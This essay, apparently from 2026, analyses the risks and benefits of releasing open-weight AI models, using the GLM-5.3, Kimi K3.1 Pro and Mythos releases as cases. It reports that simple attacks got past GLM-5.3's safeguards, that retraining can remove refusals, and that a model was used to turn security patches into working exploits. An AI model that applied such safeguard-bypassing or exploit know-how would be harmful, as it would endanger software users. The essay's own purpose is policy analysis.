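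A developer can release a harmful model without being reckless. When each member of a group can act alone, the decision falls to whoever most underestimates the danger. In 2016 the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse. Suppose a release would do net harm of 1 unit, and ten well-meaning developers independently estimate its value, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1 unit. Each developer has a 16% chance of wrongly concluding that the release would do good, so there is an 82% chance that at least one of them will.

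The number of developers able to build a given model also grows with time. When only one company can build it, that company's caution is enough to prevent a careless release. Its caution has less effect as others catch up, so how much a careful developer can achieve depends largely on how far behind the others are.

### How far behind open models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score on a general index of ability. On December 3, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, and this gap will keep growing until a better open model appears.

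Open models seem to be further behind at hacking. In October, Barry estimated for the research group Epoch AI that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). In July, AISI had put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).

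How far open models appear to lag depends on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?* compared scores on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train their models for tests they have seen, so the private benchmarks may give the better estimate.

Raschka also notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they had not released. When companies hold models back for a long time, open developers therefore look closer to the frontier than they are.

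### What the Mythos hold achieved

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February | Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models |
| April 7 | It announced Mythos Preview, for cyber-defence partners only |
| June 9 | It released Mythos-class models generally, with stronger safeguards |
| August 14 | Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and held back the weights for two weeks |
| Late August | Z.ai published the weights |
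| September 29 | Anthropic published its analysis of GLM-5.3 |

Constantin reports that by early October, Anthropic was saying Z.ai's GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. According to SC Magazine UK's *More Mythos-like models are coming*, Anthropic had expected many other companies to have such models within six to twelve months. Z.ai was roughly on schedule counting from February, and early counting from the April announcement.

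If Anthropic had released Mythos in February with the safeguards it then had, criminals might have been able to use it about six months before they could download GLM-5.3. By waiting for better safeguards, Anthropic probably denied them most of those six months. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's own analysis, reports that the company's partners used Mythos to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software.

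The value of a head start depends on how fast defenders can fix the flaws they find. If they fix half of the remaining serious flaws every three months, they will have fixed 75% after six months but only about 10% after two weeks. Anthropic's hold was therefore long enough to be useful, while Z.ai's mostly allowed time for final checks.

Security fixes can also help attackers. Open-source developers often publish the code for a fix before users receive the update, and anyone who reads the code can work out the flaw. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, used GLM-5.3 to turn such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The user only had to visit a malicious website. Defenders now have to deliver updates faster as well as find flaws sooner.

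In June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) agreed with Western cybersecurity agencies that nobody could keep powerful hacking abilities from malicious users any longer. This is a good argument against relying on permanent restrictions, but a weaker one against temporary restrictions, which are useful precisely because these abilities will spread.

A more serious challenge is that the danger may have been exaggerated. A few weeks before the end of October, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had been released with open weights in April. GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month, and Lambert saw little public evidence that much had changed. A wave of critical flaws in widely used software followed, which some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models &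 cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the argument but was nervous about it, and doubted that "fine" was the right word for an expensive and turbulent period.

Neither the quiet weeks nor the wave of flaws settles the question. Criminals need time to turn a new tool into a successful attack. Closed models find flaws too, so GLM-5.3 may have had little to do with Black October. Lambert is right that finding a flaw is only one step. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security company Irregular, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was still the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model.

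The next openly released model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is already better. Its weights came out less than five months after Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) tested both models on three new simulated networks with stronger defences.

### What open developers test before release

A developer of closed models can test its filters, monitoring and refusals together, because customers use the model with all three in place. When a developer releases a model's weights, only the refusals come with them, and users can remove even those by retraining the model. It therefore makes sense to test the most dangerous version of the model that somebody else could make.

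In July 2025, OpenAI postponed the release of its open model gpt-oss to run more safety tests. Its researchers trained copies of the model to be as good as possible at biology and hacking. Even these copies did not reach the level that OpenAI considered high risk, so it released the model in August. The developers whose open models now lead have published much less evidence of this kind.

Z.ai has been the most careful of them, at least with GLM-5.3. It gave selected security partners access to the model in controlled environments and published its scores on two hacking tests, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying open weights. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in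 Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes the researcher as calling this a sign of more sophisticated risk management.

But Z.ai had announced the length of the delay before its partners finished, which suggests that it did not expect their findings to stop the release. It then published the weights under the MIT licence, which lets people use and change a model with almost no restrictions (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes the terms). Z.ai had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems that screen requests and monitor the model's work. As critics told Baptista and Chen, such safeguards are harder to enforce once people can download and alter a model.

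Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in this result, but others had found similar weaknesses in the previous version, GLM-5.2. When the nonprofit SaferAI gave that model tasks in offensive hacking and in biology that could serve harmful purposes, the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The US government's testers at CAISI were less critical. Their *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) called the model's performance on safeguards and security "mixed".

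Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23 and promised to release the weights by November 4, as Willison (2026) reported at the time in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Those 12 days gave outsiders some chance to find problems while Moonshot could still change its mind, although, as with Z.ai, the date was already public.

DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model in January 2025 and published detailed safety tests in the journal *Nature* that September. The company rated the model's safety as moderate on its own and better with an outside filter. It also warned that people could retrain a public model to weaken its protections. The report was frank, but it came too late to affect the release.

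Alibaba published Qwen3Guard, a free set of filters, in September 2025. The filters sort requests and answers into safe, unsafe and controversial, so each user can decide how strict to be. Mistral also leaves much of the choice of safeguards to the people who use its models. This may work well for a business that wants to protect its customers, but a criminal will leave the filter off.

Some of these companies disclose little, so they may have run tests that outsiders don't know about. Disclosing little may also have lowered their grades in the AI Safety Index.

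### Why companies give models away

A company that publishes a model's weights gives away something that cost a great deal to build. This makes most sense for a company that is behind. Few customers will pay a premium for the third-best closed model, but many will try a free one. Businesses that would not send their data to a Chinese company can also run its open model on their own computers.

The company can still earn money from the model, because running a large model takes expensive hardware. Moonshot charges $2 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input to Kimi K3.1 Pro and $10 per million of output, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5, and sells a faster version for twice as much. It also sold access before it published the weights, so for a short time no other company could compete by hosting the same model.

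Some companies make their money from something other than AI models. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in July 2024 that selling access to models was not Meta's business, and that Meta did not want to depend on a competitor's closed platform. Nvidia, whose chief executive wants more American open models, sells chips to the people who run them. A good free model can be profitable for such companies, and it also lowers the prices that closed developers can charge.

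When a careful developer restricts its models, a less careful one has a chance to win business. Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 for subscribers on Saturday, June 13, the day after the Commerce Department's order led Anthropic to cut off its newest models. In *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*, Lambert (2026) called the weekend launch unusual and thought Z.ai wanted to exploit anger at Anthropic over hidden limits on AI research. Lambert added that Chinese open developers had taken every chance for such "easy marketing wins". In the two-developer game, a developer that rushes alone gets the highest payoff for much the same reason.

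The same commercial reasoning can also lead a company to keep its models closed. Alibaba did not release the weights of Qwen3-Max, its largest model in September 2025, and Mistral has withheld those of some models it sells to businesses. Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that Meta would have to be careful about what it opened, though he gave safety as the reason. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the future of open models depends more on economics than on ability. If so, several developers may stop publishing their best models once they have enough paying customers. By the calculation above, however, going from ten open developers to five would help much less than one might hope, because five developers that are each 90% likely to hold back still leave a 41% chance that at least one releases.

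### The case for openness

Open models have advantages for safety. Much of what outsiders know about GLM-5.3, for example, comes from tests they could run because its weights are public. Anthropic, Irregular, Epoch AI and the US government all published tests of it within about two months of the weights' release. None of them needed Z.ai's permission to keep testing, whereas Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra before its release. AISI also lists private hosting, adaptation to specific tasks and some kinds of safety research among the benefits of open weights. But outsiders mostly test open models after release, when a bad result can still warn people but the developer can't recall the weights.

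Openly released models can also help the victims of an attack. When Hugging Face investigated the July breach by OpenAI's models, it used GLM-5.2 because the safeguards on American frontier models blocked its requests. Filters often can't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, since both ask about the same malicious code. Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, and it offers to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. It argues that if attackers can use open tools, defenders need an "open shield". Small teams that no closed developer would choose as partners benefit most from open tools.

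Mistral's main argument for safety is that a customer who controls the model can fit the safeguards to its own work. A hospital, a school and a security company need different safeguards, and a single developer's rules may block a nurse's legitimate question about overdoses while missing a danger specific to the school. Customer control is a good way to prevent accidents and unsuitable advice, where the person running the model wants it to be safe. It doesn't prevent deliberate misuse, because someone who intends to misuse the model can choose safeguards that allow it.

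The remaining argument for open models is about power. When Mistral published its first model in September 2023, it described open models as an alternative to an emerging AI oligopoly. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute considers preventing an extreme concentration of power the clearest argument for openness, according to *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026). After the government's order in June 2026, Anthropic's customers lost access to two models, while anyone who had downloaded an open model could keep using it. If a few companies and one government could decide who may use the most powerful tools in the economy, careful releases would not protect people from them.

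Releasing models openly can help prevent concentrated power, which is a danger even if every model behaves perfectly. The case for openness can therefore hold even if the risks of misuse are large, but it depends on what else people can download. Most open models add little to those already available, so publishing them does little extra harm. The decision is harder for the few that are clearly better at something dangerous, as GLM-5.3 was in August.

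For those models, a longer delay would keep many of the benefits. Z.ai could have given several hundred defenders access for six months and then published the weights. But Kimi K3.1 Pro was already 64 days behind the frontier when its weights came out, and another six months would have put it about eight months behind. A company that waited that long by itself would probably lose its users to an open developer that released sooner.
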